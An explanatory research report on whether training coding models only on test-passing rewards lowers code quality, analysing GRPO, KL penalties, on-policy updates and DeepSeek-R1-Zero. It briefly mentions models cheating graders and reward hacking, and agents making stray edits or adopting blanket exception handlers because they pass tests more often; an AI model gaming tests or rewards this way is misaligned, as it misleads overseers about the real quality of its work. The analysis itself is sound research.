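# What could preserve code quality when language models are trained only to pass tests

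## Why test-only rewards are expected to lower code quality

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next fragment of text across a very large body of prose and code. Developers then usually tune it on examples of helpful answers. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a procedure scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For code, the most convenient score comes from tests, which run a program on known inputs and compare its outputs with the right ones. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 50 papers and found that execution (whether the code compiles and passes tests) was the primary reward both for writing programs from a description and for fixing reported issues in existing projects.

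A *test-only reward* depends only on whether, or how far, a program passes its tests. Tests measure how the code behaves, not whether a person could follow it or change it a year later, so a readable program and an unreadable one get the same reward if they do equally well on the tests. Many people conclude that training on such rewards makes a model's code harder to read and maintain, which this report calls the *drift thesis*. That conclusion needs more support, because code quality does not have to get worse just because it is not rewarded.

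### How a test result changes the model

In each short training cycle, the model receives a prompt, such as a programming problem or a bug report, and writes several candidate programs. Researchers call the model in this role the *policy*, and treat it as a probability distribution over the programs it might write for that prompt. A sandbox runs each candidate against the tests, each candidate receives a reward, and an update shifts probability towards the candidates that did well. *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (2026) sets out the standard form, in which the reward is 1 if the program gives the right output on every test and 0 otherwise. Some set-ups give partial credit. For example, Robeyns and Aitchison (2025), in *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO*, measured correctness by the share of tests passed.

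Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) describes training Qwen3-32B, an open model, with a test-only reward on about 4,500 tasks from real software projects. A patch earned 1 if it passed all of a selected set of the project's tests within five minutes, and 0 otherwise. After 200 training steps, the model solved 42% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real GitHub issues, in a single attempt, up from 23%. Together AI published pass rates and some anecdotes about the agent's working habits, but no measure of how readable its patches were.

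The usual way to turn such rewards into an update is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced. GRPO compares each answer with the others that the model wrote for the same prompt. If the group has $G$ answers with rewards $r_1, \ldots, r_G$, the *advantage* of answer $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

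A positive advantage makes every token of that answer more likely, and a negative one makes every token less likely.

Robeyns and Aitchison give two programs that add up the elements of a list whose positions are Fibonacci numbers. One imports a mathematics library that it never uses and wraps the addition in a handler for an error that cannot occur. The other declares its types, deals with the empty list first and then computes the sum in a single expression. They return the same results. Suppose that these two programs pass the tests in a group of eight and the other six fail. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each failing program gets an advantage of about −0.58. The clean program and the tangled one both get (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about 1.73.

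The two programs would have equal advantages whatever the numbers were. If a fraction $p$ of the group passes, every passing program has the advantage $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, which depends only on $p$. Together AI left out the division by the standard deviation, which changes the 1.73 to 0.75 for both programs. If all eight programs pass, all eight advantages are zero, as *RePO* (2025), a paper on a variant of GRPO, points out. A problem that the model already solves every time therefore doesn't push its style in either direction.

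### What code quality is and how people measure it

*Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies, starts from ISO/IEC 25010, the international standard for software quality, and separates readability and maintainability from correctness, speed and security. In the drift thesis, *code quality* means readability and maintainability: naming, structure, complexity, duplication and error handling, whether or not the code works.

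*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of low-quality code that produces correct output. The task was to create one helper function for printing warnings and use it throughout a C++ project. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent the first line through the new helper and the remaining lines straight to the error stream. The output is currently the same as if every line went through the helper, but if someone later changes where the helper writes, only the first line of each warning will go to the new place. A test that compares outputs can't detect the difference, but the project's maintainer treated it as grounds for rejecting the change.

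Static analysers are the least resource-intensive tools for measuring code quality. They inspect source code without running it, and either compute a number, such as a count of the independent paths through a function, or list rule violations. Robeyns and Aitchison combined several analysers into one score. Each finding has a weight, from 0.5 for a remark to 10 for a critical fault, and the score is $1/(1+W)$, where $W$ is the sum of the weights. A single finding of medium severity, with weight 2.5, lowers the score from 1 to 0.29. The score also covers security, reliability and performance, so a rise does not reflect readability alone. Code that does very little can score well because analysers find little in it to flag. Kadam reports a documented case of deleted code with a perfect maintainability score, and cites a comparison of 787,562 pairs of human and AI-written functions in which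 complexity metrics provided little information once the researchers controlled for size.

CodeHealth, a metric from the software company CodeScene, is designed to measure more directly how much effort code takes for a person to read. For Python, it checks each file for 25 "code smells", patterns such as deep nesting or duplicated blocks that often indicate problems, and scores the file from 1 to 10 based on their number and severity. A score of 9 or above counts as healthy. Borg, Hagatulah and colleagues (2026), in *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans*, cite earlier work in which CodeHealth agreed with human judgements of maintainability better than competing metrics or the average human expert did. But most of that validation comes from the same group, and two of the four authors work at CodeScene, so independent confirmation would be useful.

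Human reviewers remain the standard for judging code quality, but they are slow and expensive, and they disagree. Feitelson, a computer scientist at the Hebrew University, observes that one developer may misunderstand the variable names that another chose, and suggests that differences between people may make a comprehensive complexity metric impossible. Language models can grade code far more cheaply, but it is doubtful how well their grades track human ones. On one benchmark that Kadam reviews, model scores for readability correlated with human ratings at 0.25 for Java and 0.02 for Python, where 0 means no relation. In other experiments, model judges changed their scores after superficial edits such as renamed variables or added comments. A change in quality that appears on two measures with different faults is therefore much better evidence than a large change on one.

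### The drift thesis and the evidence behind it

When Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, released its coding model SWE-1.5 in October 2025, it explained why it had not trained the model on tests alone. With only verifiable rewards such as unit tests, Teo, Jha and colleagues wrote in *Introducing SWE-1.5*, "the models aren't incentivized to write high-quality code". They said this produces what developers call "AI slop", verbose code with too many exception handlers and other bad patterns. Cognition therefore used three kinds of grader, often all in the same training task. Tests checked correctness, rubrics covered code quality and approach, and an agent operating a web browser tried out the finished product's features. Human experts also looked for ways to cheat the graders, so that the team could fix the flaws they found.

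This is a company's observation, published without measurements. Cognition's announcement gives no quality scores for SWE-1.5 or for a model trained on tests alone, and it doesn't compare the two. Teo and colleagues say that they trained SWE-1.5 at a relatively small scale and expected much stronger effects on code quality in later models. The observation deserves some weight because people who train coding models read a great deal of their output. But it combines two claims. The first is that tests give no incentive for quality, which follows from the definition of the reward, and Robeyns and Aitchison make the same point. The second is that training on tests alone causes slop. Verbose code full of exception handlers could also come from the pretraining data, or from tuning on helpful answers, before any test-based reward was used.

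Comparisons of finished models don't settle the causal question either. Kadam cites a benchmark study in which AI agents' code was 2.3 times more verbose than code in 473 open-source Python projects, which fits the thesis. But in Kadam's own tests of thirteen current models, maintainability rose with capability, which fits poorly with the simple view that more training makes code worse. Neither result isolates the effect of the reward, because models also differ in their data, their scale, and what else their developers rewarded.

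That last difference is large, because production training often mixes other rewards with tests. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), on the training of a commercial coding model, lists rewards for coding style and communication as well as correctness, and penalties for careless tool use. During training, the model started leaving long chains of reasoning in code comments, and Cursor occasionally added more rewards when it saw such habits. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, the successor model, Composer 2.5, was trained the same way, with rewards for brevity and elegance as well as success.

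Adding a style reward also changes the advantages GRPO computes. When every program in a group passes, a test-only reward gives each one an advantage of zero. With a style reward added, the programs' rewards differ slightly because of style, and GRPO magnifies these differences when it divides by their very small standard deviation. Cursor leaves out the division for this reason. A model trained with both rewards may well write clean code, but this would be partly because the training rewarded it, so the result would be weak evidence about the drift thesis. It is still unclear what happens to quality when only passing tests is rewarded, as in the DeepSWE run.

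### Undirected drift and directed decline

Code quality could fall under a test-only reward in two ways, and they call for different remedies.

Suppose that a model writes tangled programs half the time and clean ones half the time, and that both kinds pass the tests 55% of the time. Averaged over many samples, the advantage of each kind is zero, so training favours neither. Now suppose that tangled programs pass 60% of the time and clean ones 50%. The overall pass rate is still 55%, but before dividing by the standard deviation, the average advantage is +0.05 for tangled programs and −0.05 for clean ones. Repeated updates therefore shift the model towards tangled code. This is *directed decline*, in which quality falls because worse code passes the tests more often. Blanket exception handlers that keep programs from crashing on odd inputs could cause this kind of decline. If the pass rates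 were swapped, the same arithmetic would push the model towards clean code.

*Undirected drift* is change, through chance or side effects, in a trait that the reward doesn't push either way. Chance matters most on hard problems. If only one program in a group of eight passes, its advantage under GRPO is about 2.65, and training makes whatever style it happened to have more likely along with the solution. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO gives extra weight to questions the model gets nearly all right or nearly all wrong, because it divides by the standard deviation.

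Together AI found that an agent might reach a correct patch in its first ten steps and then go on to edit random files. Because the tests still passed, the reward reinforced the stray edits along with the useful ones, and training could collapse as these habits built up. To prevent this, the team excluded from the training update every attempt that ran out of context, time or steps, so that an agent earned reward only for work it deliberately submitted. Their evidence comes from training a smaller model with and without this filter, and they did not report how many stray edits it prevented.

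The training algorithm can also have side effects. The original form of GRPO averages each answer's update over the answer's length, so a long wrong answer receives a weaker penalty per token than a short wrong one. Kadam cites work showing that this bias lengthens responses, especially incorrect ones, and adds that nobody has directly studied its effect on code quality. If it does make code wordier, even perfect tests would not fix the problem, because it comes from the update formula.

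The distinction between undirected drift and directed decline matters because a force may stop one and not the other. Anything that holds a model close to where it started can be enough to stop drift, since the test reward doesn't oppose it. But it only penalizes directed decline, and a large enough gain in passed tests will outweigh the penalty. A link between clean structure and correctness can make the test reward favor clean structure, but it doesn't protect traits that have no effect on the tests, such as the wording of a comment.

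Five forces could plausibly keep quality from falling under a test-only reward:

- Many training set-ups include a penalty for moving away from the starting model, whose habits of style come largely from code that people wrote.
- Reinforcement learning on a model's own samples tends to stay near the starting model even without that penalty.
- Clean structure may itself make a program more likely to be correct, in which case tests reward it indirectly.
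- A model that has to reread and debug its own code over many steps may succeed more often when that code is legible.
- Reinforcement runs are short beside pretraining, and may end before they have moved the model's style very far.

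## The penalty for moving away from the starting model

Many developers subtract a penalty from the reward that grows as the model moves away from a *reference model*, usually a frozen copy of the starting model. The penalty should protect the habits of style that the model learned from human-written code, even though no test measures them. *Execution-based Code Generation using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes an early system for code that combined rewards from running programs with a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model. The amount of protection depends on the penalty's weight, and many recent recipes make that weight tiny or remove the penalty.

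### How the penalty works

The usual measure of how far a model has moved is the *KL divergence*. For a given prompt, let $a(y)$ be the probability that the starting model writes program $y$, and let $q(y)$ be the probability that the model in training writes it. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, a) = \sum_y q(y) \ln \frac{q(y)}{a(y)}$$

The logarithm measures how much more likely a program has become, and the sum averages this over the programs the model now writes. With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*. If every program the model now writes is twice as likely as at the start, the divergence is ln 2, about 0.69 nats. If no probabilities have changed, it is zero. There are too many possible programs to sum over, so GRPO estimates the divergence token by token on the programs it has sampled.

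Training then maximizes the average reward minus a multiple of the divergence:

$$J(q) = \mathbb{E}_{q}[r(y)] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, a)$$

The multiplier β, called the *KL coefficient*, sets how much reward is subtracted for each nat of divergence from the starting model. At β = 0.1, each nat subtracts 0.1. If the reward is 1 for passing and 0 for failing, moving one nat further increases the training objective only if the pass rate rises by more than ten percentage points.

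It is possible to work out exactly which distribution over programs would be best under this objective. Define

$$p_\beta(y) = \frac{a(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives $r(y) = \beta \ln \frac{p_\beta(y)}{a(y)} + \beta \ln Z$. Putting this into the objective gives

$$J(q) = \beta \ln Z - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_\beta)$$

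The first term doesn't depend on $q$, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same. So the objective is highest when $q = p_\beta$. Ideal training would therefore multiply each program's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescale so the probabilities sum to 1. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) gives this standard formula as the basis of direct preference optimization, a popular method for training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

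### What happens to quality in the ideal case

With a pass-or-fail reward, the formula multiplies the probability of every passing program by the same number, $e^{1/\beta}$, and that of every failing program by 1. After rescaling, the ratio between the probabilities of any two passing programs is the same as before. If the starting model was three times as likely to write the clean version of a correct solution as the tangled one, the trained model is too.

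In *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, Dymetman (2026) shows that as β gets smaller, the optimum approaches what he calls the *filtered model*, which is the starting model with its failing programs removed and the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged. He proves that, of all the distributions that always pass, this one is closest to the starting model in KL divergence. Without the penalty, a model that writes one ugly passing program every time gets the same reward as a model that keeps the full variety of the starting model's passing programs. With the penalty, the second model scores higher because it is closer to the starting model.

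This gives a simple formula for quality. Let the pass rate on a prompt rise from $\mu_0$ to $\mu_1$, and let $Q_P$ and $Q_F$ be the mean quality of passing and failing programs. In the ideal case, training changes only the mix of the two groups and leaves the programs within each group in proportion, so mean quality changes by

$$\Delta Q = (\mu_1 - \mu_0)(Q_P - Q_F)$$

Suppose that the pass rate rises from 0.3 to 0.9, and that on a quality scale from 0 to 1 passing programs average 0.70 and failing ones 0.60. Mean quality then rises from 0.63 to 0.69. If passing programs average only 0.55 and failing ones still average 0.60, mean quality falls from 0.585 to 0.555. Whether mean quality rises or falls therefore depends on whether passing programs are cleaner than failing ones, an empirical question that a later section takes up. The comparison has to be between programs written for the same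 prompt, because easy problems produce more passing programs and may also produce simpler ones.

In the ideal case, the penalty also limits directed decline. In the earlier example, half of the model's programs were tangled, and 60% of these passed, compared with 50% of the clean ones. Tangled programs therefore make up 0.30/0.55, or about 55%, of those that pass. Even with a vanishingly small penalty, the ideal model's share of tangled programs would rise from 50% to about 55% and no further.

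The rise in pass rate from 0.3 to 0.9 costs

$$0.9 \ln\frac{0.9}{0.3} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.7} \approx 0.79 \text{ nats}$$

For 0.9 to be the ideal pass rate, training has to raise the odds of passing from 3:7 to 9:1, a factor of 21. Training multiplies the odds by $e^{1/\beta}$, so β has to be 1/ln 21, or about 0.33. In practice, developers use values such as 0.001, as Robeyns and Aitchison did in their runs on Python problems. At that value, the formula multiplies the odds by $e^{1000}$, a number with 435 digits. Raising the pass rate from 0.3 to 1 would move the model about 1.2 nats from its starting point, which multiplied by β is a penalty of 0.0012, against a reward gain of 0.7.

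A weak penalty on gains in correctness isn't bad in itself, since developers want correct programs. In theory it need not hurt style either, because in the ideal case even a tiny penalty coefficient β keeps the relative probabilities of passing programs the same as in the starting model, but real training doesn't reach that ideal case.

### Why real training departs from the ideal

To reach the ideal result, a model must raise the probability of every passing program and lower that of every failing one. On a hard problem, it often can't tell which of its programs will pass. Suppose it can only choose how often to write in each style. In the example above, the average reward is then 0.6 for tangled programs and 0.5 for clean ones, and the best trade-off multiplies the odds of tangled code by $e^{0.1/\beta}$. The table shows how β affects the two cases. The pass rates assume a model that always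 knows which of its programs will pass, while the shares of tangled code assume one that can only choose its style.

| β | Best pass rate, starting from 30% | Best share of tangled code, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 52% |
| 0.33 | 90% | 58% |
| 0.2 | 98% | 62% |
| 0.05 | over 99.9% | 88% |
| 0.001 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A model that can't perfectly separate its passing programs from its failing ones, trained with β = 0.001, would end up writing almost only tangled code and gain five percentage points in pass rate. Real models fall between these two extremes because they learn both to solve problems and to favour styles that tend to pass.

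Dymetman argues more generally that when a model can't represent the filtered model exactly, which he considers the usual situation, lowering β tends to push it towards a few passing answers instead of the full range. His toy example has five possible outputs, three of which pass, with probabilities of 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36 in the filtered model. He compares two imperfect candidates. The first stays close to those proportions but passes only 93% of the time, while the second passes 98% of the time but puts 0.88 of its probability on a single output. Calculating from his numbers, the second scores better on the objective once β falls below about 0.06, so a coefficient of 0.001 is far into the region where a few extra points of pass rate outweigh a large loss of variety. The argument shows that the passing answers aren't guaranteed to keep their proportions, but not whether the ones that survive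 would be clean or ugly.

GRPO's update rule causes further departures, one of which comes from dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Kaddour (2026) explains in *Target Policy Optimization* that this kind of scaling is meant to give the same update for scores of 1, 0 and −1 as for scores of 100, 0 and −100, which makes sense because both sets rank three answers the same way. But scaling also changes how much reward counts relative to divergence. It raises the difference in reward between a pass and a failure from 1 to $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the pass rate. That difference is 2 when half the programs pass, 3.3 when 90% pass and 10 when 1% pass, so the same β restrains the model less. With large groups and training run to convergence, holding the pass rate at 0.9 in the example above would take a β of about 1.1 instead of 0.33.

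The balance also shifts from problem to problem. *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that the absolute advantages in a group of $G$ answers add up to $2G\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the share of answers that pass. For a group of eight, this is 8 when half the answers pass, about 5.3 when only one passes, and zero when all or none do. The penalty applies whether or not the answers pass, so on problems that the model always solves, it is the only direct force, pulling the model back towards the reference. Some developers now discard those problems during training. *DAPO* (2025), an open training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, keeps sampling until it has a full batch of prompts on which some answers pass and others fail. Adding a KL penalty to such a recipe would protect style less than one might think, because the problems on which the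 penalty acts alone would be discarded before the update.

Scaling doesn't affect the ratio between two passing programs, because both still get the same advantage, but averaging each update over the answer's length, as GRPO originally did, does. If two passing programs of 100 and 400 tokens both have an advantage of 1.73, each token gets a weight of 0.0173 in the short one and 0.0043 in the long one. Training therefore favours short passing answers over long ones with the same reward. This could make code tidier or more cryptic, while the bias towards long failing answers, described earlier, could make it wordier. In a model that reasons before it answers, most of the tokens may be reasoning, so the program's own length may matter little.

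*DAPO* reports gibberish and repeated words in very long answers, and concludes that averaging over length penalized these patterns too weakly. Changing the update to count every token in the batch equally raised the score on a mathematics competition only from 41 to 42, but the paper also reports more stable training and healthier growth in answer length. The training used mathematics, so the finding applies to code only by analogy.

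Chance also affects which styles the model comes to favor. The ideal formula raises the probability of every passing program, including ones the model rarely writes, but GRPO works from a small sample, often 8 or 16 answers. Yu and colleagues show that an answer outside the sample gets no direct signal from the reward, and that its probability changes only because it shares parameters with the sampled answers. Styles that happen to be sampled therefore gain probability relative to equally good styles that were not.

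All of these departures can be added to the quality formula. If the mean quality of passing and failing programs also changes during training, by $\Delta Q_P$ and $\Delta Q_F$, then

$$\Delta Q = (\mu_1 - \mu_0)(Q_P - Q_F) + \mu_1 \Delta Q_P + (1 - \mu_1)\Delta Q_F$$

In the ideal case, the last two terms are zero. In the favourable example, where quality rose by 0.06, a fall of 0.07 in the quality of passing programs would be enough to cancel the gain. To protect code quality in practice, a penalty would have to keep $\Delta Q_P$ small, so it matters how large the penalty is for a change of style.

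### How little a change of style costs

Suppose the starting model wraps one program in five in a blanket exception handler, and training makes it do so every time. If nothing else changes, each program the model now writes is five times as likely as before, so the divergence is ln 5, or about 1.6 nats per program, regardless of the program's length. This is only about twice the divergence needed to raise the pass rate from 0.3 to 0.9.

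At β = 0.001, the penalty for 1.6 nats is 0.0016 of reward. If using the handlers everywhere raises the pass rate by even a fifth of a percentage point, the net reward goes up. Ten such habits, if independent, would add up to 16 nats, and a gain of 1.6 percentage points would offset the penalty. At β = 0.33, a single habit would subtract 0.53 from the reward, and hardly any stylistic habit would raise the pass rate enough to offset that.

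The penalty for losing a good habit can be even smaller. KL divergence averages over what the trained model writes, so it penalises new behaviour heavily and the loss of old behaviour only lightly. If the starting model writes a helpful comment in one program out of five, dropping all such comments adds ln(1/0.8), or about 0.22 nats, to the divergence. The penalty gives real protection only to habits that the starting model shows nearly all the time. If it names its variables sensibly in 99 programs out of 100, switching to bad names everywhere adds ln 100, or about 4.6 nats. At β = 0.001, a rise of half a percentage point in pass rate would outweigh even that.

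Undirected drift is easier to stop, but the pull towards the reference is still proportional to β. At β = 0.001, the objective differs by only 0.0016 between writing blanket handlers one time in five and always writing them, while pass-or-fail rewards vary between programs with a standard deviation of up to 0.5. I expect such a weak pull to correct chance drift very slowly, and perhaps not within a training run.

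### Which recipes still use the penalty

Larger coefficients were common when most reinforcement learning on language models used human preferences. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) tested coefficients of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, which are 50 to 200 times as large as 0.001, to see whether they would stop a model from forgetting other abilities during such training. Larger values helped somewhat but only partly preserved those abilities, and averaging the weights of models from before and after training gave a much better trade-off.

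Several recipes for training on checkable answers have since removed the penalty. *DAPO* gives the clearest reason. Training on human preferences aims to adjust a model's behaviour without taking it far from the starting model, but a model that learns to reason at length has to move far from it, so *DAPO* argues that the restriction serves no purpose. This is a reasonable argument about reasoning, but it doesn't consider traits that developers would like to keep, such as a readable style. The paper's results table adds its techniques one at a time but doesn't include a separate test of removing the penalty. *UloRL* (2025), on training with very long outputs, follows *DAPO* in leaving it out. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) also leaves it out, setting the weight on the KL term to 0.0 when training models of about 7 billion parameters that could run Python code.

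Other developers keep the penalty, mainly because it makes training more stable. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), a study of prolonged training, acknowledges the arguments for removing it but finds that it helps keep the model's outputs varied and prevent overfitting to misleading rewards. Kaddour reports a toy task in which a small model earned a reward only if it produced every token in a sequence correctly. With seven-token sequences, GRPO got 14.5% wrong with a KL penalty and 66.6% wrong without one. But that penalty measured distance from the recent version of the model that had produced the samples. It kept individual updates small but didn't tie the model to its starting point, so the result doesn't show that a penalty would preserve style.

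Models trained with a penalty can also move by very different amounts. Ghosh, Bhargava and colleagues (2026), in *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models*, trained three models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters with a penalty for diverging from a fixed reference model. On school mathematics problems, the divergence stayed bounded for all three. The two larger models moved further, with occasional spikes, while the smallest moved relatively little and still reached the highest accuracy. On science questions, the smallest model's divergence stayed near zero, while the other two models' divergence kept growing. We therefore can't infer from the coefficient alone how much of a model's original behaviour survives.

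Some developers keep the penalty but change the model it is measured against. *Scaling Up RL* reports that, as training goes on, the KL term can come to dominate and the updates shrink. Its remedy is to periodically replace the reference model with a recent copy of the model being trained. Each replacement resets the divergence to zero, so the model can keep changing.

These resets matter a great deal for code style. If the model reached its ideal distribution before each reset, each round would multiply every program's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, so the total factor after $i$ rounds would be $e^{ir/\beta}$. A single round with a coefficient of β/$i$ has the same optimum. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared the two approaches in training on human preferences and found that resets worked better in practice than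 shrinking the coefficient on the same schedule. It attributes this to the penalty keeping the model close to the good region it found in the previous round. This helps the model earn reward, but the penalty now preserves the habits of a partly trained model. Any decline in style before a reset becomes part of the new reference, and the penalty then discourages the model from undoing it.

The recipes that keep the penalty at 0.001, reset it or drop it therefore do little to stop code quality from declining if training consistently pushes quality down. If models trained in these ways still write clean code, the penalty is probably not the main reason. Reinforcement learning may stay close to the starting model for other reasons, or clean code may pass tests more often.

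### How DeepSeek-R1-Zero became hard to read

The best-known case of an unrewarded trait getting worse during training comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning alone, starting from a pretrained model that had not been tuned on examples of helpful answers. The training rewarded correct answers, which for programming problems meant passing test cases, and rewarded putting the reasoning and the answer inside the right tags. It did not reward readable reasoning. The model's average accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese within a single answer.

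DeepSeek used a KL penalty in this run, with a coefficient of 0.001. Every 400 steps, the team replaced the reference model with the latest version of the model being trained, which comes to about 25 replacements over 10,400 steps. If each round had reached its ideal distribution, which is unlikely, the combined effect would have been that of a coefficient of about 0.00004. The team replaced the reference because it expected the model to move far from its starting point over thousands of steps and wanted to leave it room to explore.

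Such a penalty would be too small to prevent language mixing. If the starting model switched languages in one answer out of a hundred, switching every time would add a penalty of 4.6 nats, which would lower the reward by 0.0046. When the reference model was next replaced, the new one would have the same habit and the penalty would disappear. The one-in-a-hundred rate is only an illustration, but the penalty stays small for any habit that the starting model shows occasionally. *DeepSeek-R1* suggests that this model may well have had the habit, since its pretraining data were mostly in Chinese and English.

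The team's next model, DeepSeek-R1, got an extra reward equal to the share of words in its reasoning that were in the target language. To test this reward, the team trained a smaller, 7-billion-parameter model with and without it. Language consistency gradually got worse during training without the reward but stayed stable with it. With the reward, performance on mathematics was about the same and performance on a coding benchmark was slightly lower.

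This comparison is better evidence than DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which started from a model without any tuning on conversations, so some of its poor readability may have been there from the beginning. The smaller model had already learned from readable examples, and its language consistency fell during reinforcement learning. The slight loss on coding might mean that mixing languages helped the model solve problems, which would make this a directed decline, or only that a second reward drew some of the training away from correctness. One comparison on one small model can't show which explanation is right.

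DeepSeek tried to fix the problem with the language reward and thousands of examples of readable reasoning, which it used to tune the model before the first reinforcement stage of DeepSeek-R1. It did not strengthen the penalty in that stage, keeping the coefficient at 0.001 and still replacing the reference every 400 steps. Before that stage, the tuned model scored 59.0% on the mathematics competition, well below DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 77.9%, which the team attributed to the small number of examples. Reinforcement learning then raised the score to 74.0%.

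The case shows that an unrewarded trait can get worse even with a KL penalty, but code is more constrained than reasoning. A program that breaks the rules of its language will fail every test, whereas a chain of reasoning can take any form that leads to the right answer. DeepSeek also didn't measure how readable the model's programs were, so the run provides no direct evidence that its code got worse.

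### Bad habits get the same protection

A KL penalty does not distinguish good habits from bad ones. It measures how improbable the new programs are under the starting model, which is a poor guide to quality because a model's perplexity on a piece of code, a related measure, barely correlates with the code's CodeHealth score. Renaming every variable from one sensible scheme to another can increase the penalty more than adding a single harmful exception handler.

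The penalty also compares the two models only on the prompts used in training. A model trained on short contest problems could keep its style on those problems but write differently when asked to maintain a large project, and the penalty would not measure that change.

When the starting model already writes poor code, the penalty hinders improvement. Suppose the model puts needless exception handlers in 60% of its programs, programs without them pass ten percentage points more often, and training can change only how often the model uses them. With β = 0.33, the best trade-off would still leave the handlers in about 53% of programs. With β = 0.001, almost no programs would have them. If the verbose code that Teo and colleagues complained about comes from pretraining or from tuning on helpful answers, a strong KL penalty would help preserve it.

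## Why reinforcement learning stays near its starting point without a penalty

Even with the KL coefficient at zero, a model trained with reinforcement learning tends to stay near its starting point. The training is *on-policy*, meaning the model learns only from programs it has just written, so training mostly changes how often the model does things it already does. In *supervised fine-tuning*, a model instead learns to imitate examples that people or other models wrote, which can be very unlike its own work.

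Suppose a model writes in a certain cryptic style once in a thousand programs. Fine-tuning on examples in that style would make the style more likely at every step. But in reinforcement learning, a group of eight samples has less than a 1% chance of containing such a program, and the reward can't reinforce a program the model hasn't written.

### How on-policy updates limit movement

At each update, the model mostly samples programs that it already finds likely, and the reward picks out those that pass. Let $q_t(y)$ be the model's distribution after $t$ updates and $\mu_t$ its pass rate. With a pass-or-fail reward $r(y)$, the passing samples follow the distribution

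$$f_t(y) = \frac{q_t(y)\, r(y)}{\mu_t}$$

and the update moves the model some way towards $f_t$. This target only rescales the model's own probabilities, so it tends to be close. Its divergence from the current model is $-\ln \mu_t$, which is about 0.11 nats at a pass rate of 90% and 0.69 nats at 50%. On a problem that the model solves once in a hundred attempts, it is 4.6 nats, so the argument is weaker for hard problems.

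Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, turned this idea into a theorem. Their Lemma 5.1 concerns a single step. If you sample from any distribution $p$ over a finite set of outputs and keep only those that pass, the result $f$ is the closest distribution to $p$ that always passes:

$$f = \arg\min_{q \,:\, \mathbb{E}_q[r] = 1} \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$$

For any $q$ that always passes, $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, f) - \ln \mu$, where $\mu$ is the pass rate of $p$. The second term is the same for every such $q$, and the first is zero only when $q = f$, so $q = f$ minimizes $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$.

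Theorem 5.2 extends this to a whole training run. Let $a$ be the starting model, $\Pi$ the set of distributions that the model can represent, and $P^*$ the set of distributions that always pass. Under the theorem's conditions, training on the reward alone converges to

$$q_\infty = \arg\min_{q \in P^* \cap \Pi} \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, a)$$

Training arrives at the policy closest to its starting point that the model can represent and that always passes the tests, even though the reward has no term for distance.

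The theorem's conditions are demanding. The set of outputs must be finite, the reward must be pass-or-fail, and $\Pi$ must be a convex family. Shenfeld and colleagues give exponential families as an example. Their proof also needs each update to fit the target $f_t$ exactly, or with errors that add up to a finite total. It assumes that every representable policy gives every output some probability, and that some representable policy never fails. Those two assumptions conflict unless every output passes, so the theorem makes sense only as a statement about a limit that training approaches. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks don't generally have the required geometry, and they present the theorem as an explanation of a tendency.

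### What the theorem implies for code

If a model could represent any distribution over programs, the always-passing policy closest to the starting model would be the starting model restricted to its passing programs. This is Dymetman's filtered model, and it would keep the same balance between clean and tangled solutions among those programs. Ideal training with a tiny KL penalty also approaches this filtered model.

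But in the theorem, distance from the starting model matters only for choosing among policies that always pass. Unlike a KL penalty, the on-policy bias doesn't penalize movement away from the starting model. In the earlier example, tangled programs passed 60% of the time and clean ones 50%, and the model could change only how often it used each style. No mixture of the two always passes, so the theorem doesn't apply. The average reward rises with the share of tangled code, so training without a penalty would keep increasing that share until all of the code was tangled. The on-policy bias may therefore limit drift that has no effect on reward, but it does little to prevent a decline in quality that raises the pass rate.

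### Reinforcement learning and forgetting

Shenfeld and colleagues tested their account by measuring how much a model forgets when it learns something new. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a small open model, separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use. For each task, they compared supervised fine-tuning to GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward and no KL penalty. They trained dozens of models with different settings to compare the two methods at the same accuracy on the new task. They measured forgetting with six benchmarks unrelated to the training, covering common sense, truthfulness, general knowledge, instruction following and short programming problems.

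As accuracy on the new task rose, scores on these benchmarks stayed nearly flat with GRPO but fell with supervised fine-tuning. The drop was sharpest after training on mathematics, where even small gains in accuracy came with large losses on the benchmarks. A robot-control model that learned to pick up a can showed the same difference between the two methods.

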